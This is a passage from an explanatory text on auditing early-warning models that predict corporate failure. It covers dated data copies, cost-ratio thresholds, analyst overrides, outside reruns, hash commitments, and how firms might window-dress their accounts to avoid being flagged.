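Auditors need a dated copy of the data used for scoring, because companies may later correct their accounts. Suppose a firm reported debts of €2 million in March and corrected the figure to €3 million in September. An auditor who reran the March scores from the current database would wrongly conclude that the model had failed to account for €1 million of debt. The copy should record both the day each figure describes and the day the authority received it. Auditors can then quickly test for leakage by checking that no figure arrived after the scoring day.

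The authority must also keep the copy until the model's forecasts can be tested. If the model looks 18 months ahead and the authority deletes the data after a year, the data behind each forecast will be gone before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

Random forests and many other methods use random numbers in training, so the same program can produce a slightly different model each time. The audit file should contain the trained model itself and the random seed, the number that makes the sequence repeatable. Each flag should be recorded with the version of the model that produced it. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that traditional model checks assume a system stays the same between reviews, which is false for systems that retrain themselves continually. The problem is much smaller for a failure model that its developers retrain once a year, but a validation report from 2026 still doesn't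 describe the 2027 model.

The official responsible for the programme should sign and date the cost ratio (the cost of a missed failure divided by the cost of a false alarm) and record the estimates behind it. A signed ratio of 6, for example, gives a threshold of 1/7, or 14.3%. If the auditor finds a threshold of 5% in the code, which implies a ratio of 19, then either someone changed the threshold or the signed ratio was never used to set it. This comparison works only for calibrated probabilities, so the auditor must first correct for the effect of any class weights.

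Requiring someone to sign off on how a model weighs its errors makes a political choice visible. Aldridge and Krawciw want formal review of the weight that fraud-detection models give each type of error, partly because a model tuned only to catch fraud can turn away legitimate customers from some groups more often than others. A corporate-failure model might similarly flag sound young firms or a whole struggling industry. Breaking down false alarms by firm age, size and sector would reveal this.

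An auditor who has no record of past thresholds can mistake a longer list of flagged firms for a better model. A ministry that lowered its threshold mid-year, as in the earlier comparison of two Banque de France lists, could report much higher recall even though its model was no better.

When an analyst overrides the model, the file should show the model's recommendation, the analyst's decision, and the analyst's reason, written down before anyone knew the outcome. Supervisors can then use the threshold rule to test the overrides. Suppose the cost ratio is 10, so the threshold is 9.1%, and analysts removed 200 firms from the list. If 10 of those firms fail, the failure rate is 5%, give or take 3 percentage points, which is below the threshold, so the analysts were right to remove them. If 30 fail, the rate is 15% and the analysts made the list worse.

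Firms that analysts added are harder to judge, because visits may have saved some of them.

Companies that are bought by a competitor or close voluntarily can be counted as survivors or as failures, and the choice affects a model's measured precision. Suppose that of 1,000 flagged firms, 100 enter insolvency proceedings in court and 50 are bought or close voluntarily. Precision is 10% if the 50 count as survivors and 15% if they count as failures. The authority should choose the rule before it sees the results, because otherwise someone will be tempted to choose the one that gives the better figure.

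### A test that an outsider can rerun

An outsider should start by reproducing the list officials received. Getting the same 1,000 flags shows that the file is complete and the published figures describe the real model. It doesn't show that the test was sound, because a leak in the data would produce the same flags again.

Suppose a model scores 50,000 firms, of which 500 fail. It flags 1,000 and catches 150 of the failures. The rerun gives exactly those numbers. The outsider then checks the dates and finds that 40 of the 150 had already gone to court by the scoring day, so they needed no forecast:

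| | As published | Without the 40 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 500 | 460 |
| Failures caught | 150 | 110 |
| False alarms | 850 | 850 |
| Recall | 30% | 24% |
| Break-even ratio | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Relative usefulness at a cost ratio of 10 | 13% | 5% |

For an authority with a cost ratio of 7, the correction changes the model from useful to harmful. The outsider should therefore be free to change the test as well as repeat it, for example by removing a suspicious input, choosing other test years or adding a simple logistic regression for comparison.

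Confidential data are the main obstacle to outside audits. The Signaux Faibles team's documentation is public, but according to *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques*, the model and its tax data are held on the tax authority's own data platform. A researcher with only the public material can study the method but can't measure its errors. The authority could run approved researchers' test programs on the protected data and return only totals. It could also publish artificial data so that outsiders could check that the code runs, but results on invented firms wouldn't show how well the model predicts real failures.

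At little cost, the authority can give the public some assurance that officials did not alter the forecasts afterwards, without revealing any company's score. A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. On the scoring day, the authority adds a long random string to its list, so that nobody can work out the contents by testing guesses, and publishes the hash of the result. Eighteen months later, an auditor recalculates the hash. If it matches the published one, nobody has altered the list since the scoring day.

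### Would disclosure help companies to avoid a flag?

The strongest argument for keeping a model secret is that companies could arrange their accounts to suit a model they understand. For example, the Z-score formula has been public since 1968. A manufacturer with a Z-score of 1.75 is in the distress zone, which ends at 1.81. If it replaces short-term loans worth 10% of its assets with long-term ones just before its financial year ends, its working capital rises by 10% of assets and its Z-score rises by 0.12 to 1.87, which is in the grey zone.

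A firm that exchanges short-term debt for longer-term debt just before year-end deserves a better score if it really has several more years to repay, because it is safer. If it has agreed to reverse the exchange in January, the exchange is manipulation, since it only makes the accounts look better.

Even a few such firms can make a model much less useful. The invented model from the first section caught 14 failing firms. If 5 of them had learned to avoid a flag, its recall would have fallen from 70% to 45% and its break-even ratio would have risen from 6.1 to 9.6.

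How many firms would try to avoid a flag depends on its consequences. A firm has a strong motive to avoid a central bank grade that makes its loans less attractive to banks. It has less reason to avoid a confidential offer of help, which a few firms might even want. But it has a strong motive again if it suspects that the tax office, often its creditor, will see the list of flagged firms.

Deputies raised a related objection at the 2026 hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale. Philippe Latombe pointed out that a court had let the administration withhold the algorithm of Parcoursup, the national system for university admissions, because publication might expose security flaws. Pénicaud replied that British officials prefer to repair such flaws and publish anyway. This is a good answer about software, but it only partly applies to early-warning models, because companies still have a motive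 to look healthy after a model is updated.

An authority can disclose a model's performance without disclosing its formula. It can publish the recall, precision, cost ratio, definition of failure, test years and number of overrides, because none of these helps a firm avoid being flagged. The exact weights and latest cut-offs are more sensitive, and the authority can reserve them for auditors bound to secrecy. Hiding whether a factor raises or lowers the estimated risk protects very little, because finance directors already know, for example, that lenders dislike debt.

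Authorities should also explain what they withhold. The French tax office scored only 1.6 for transparency in *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques*. The court accepted that the office might be protecting its inspection methods and taxpayers' secrets, but suggested that it should say so openly.

A model is harder for companies to manipulate if it relies more on records kept by others. A company draws up its own balance sheet, but the social security agency records whether it has paid its contributions, and its suppliers know whether it has paid its bills. The owner of a model that uses such records can therefore publish more about it.

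An auditor can measure how exposed a model is to manipulation by changing the flagged firms' most easily adjusted figures by a plausible amount, such as 5% of assets, and counting how many flags disappear. If only 3 in 100 disappear, disclosing the model's formula carries little risk. A model that loses 30 in 100 is fragile even while its formula is secret, because ordinary differences in accounting could also move firms across the threshold.

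If companies are manipulating their accounts to avoid a warning, unusually many should score just below the threshold. If 800 firms score within a narrow band around it, about 400 should fall on each side, perhaps with a few more on the safer side, and chance would rarely move either count by more than about 28. A split of 500 just below the threshold and 300 just above it would therefore suggest manipulation. Analysts who spare borderline firms would produce the same pattern in the final grades, so the auditor should count the model's original scores, which are stored separately in the audit file.
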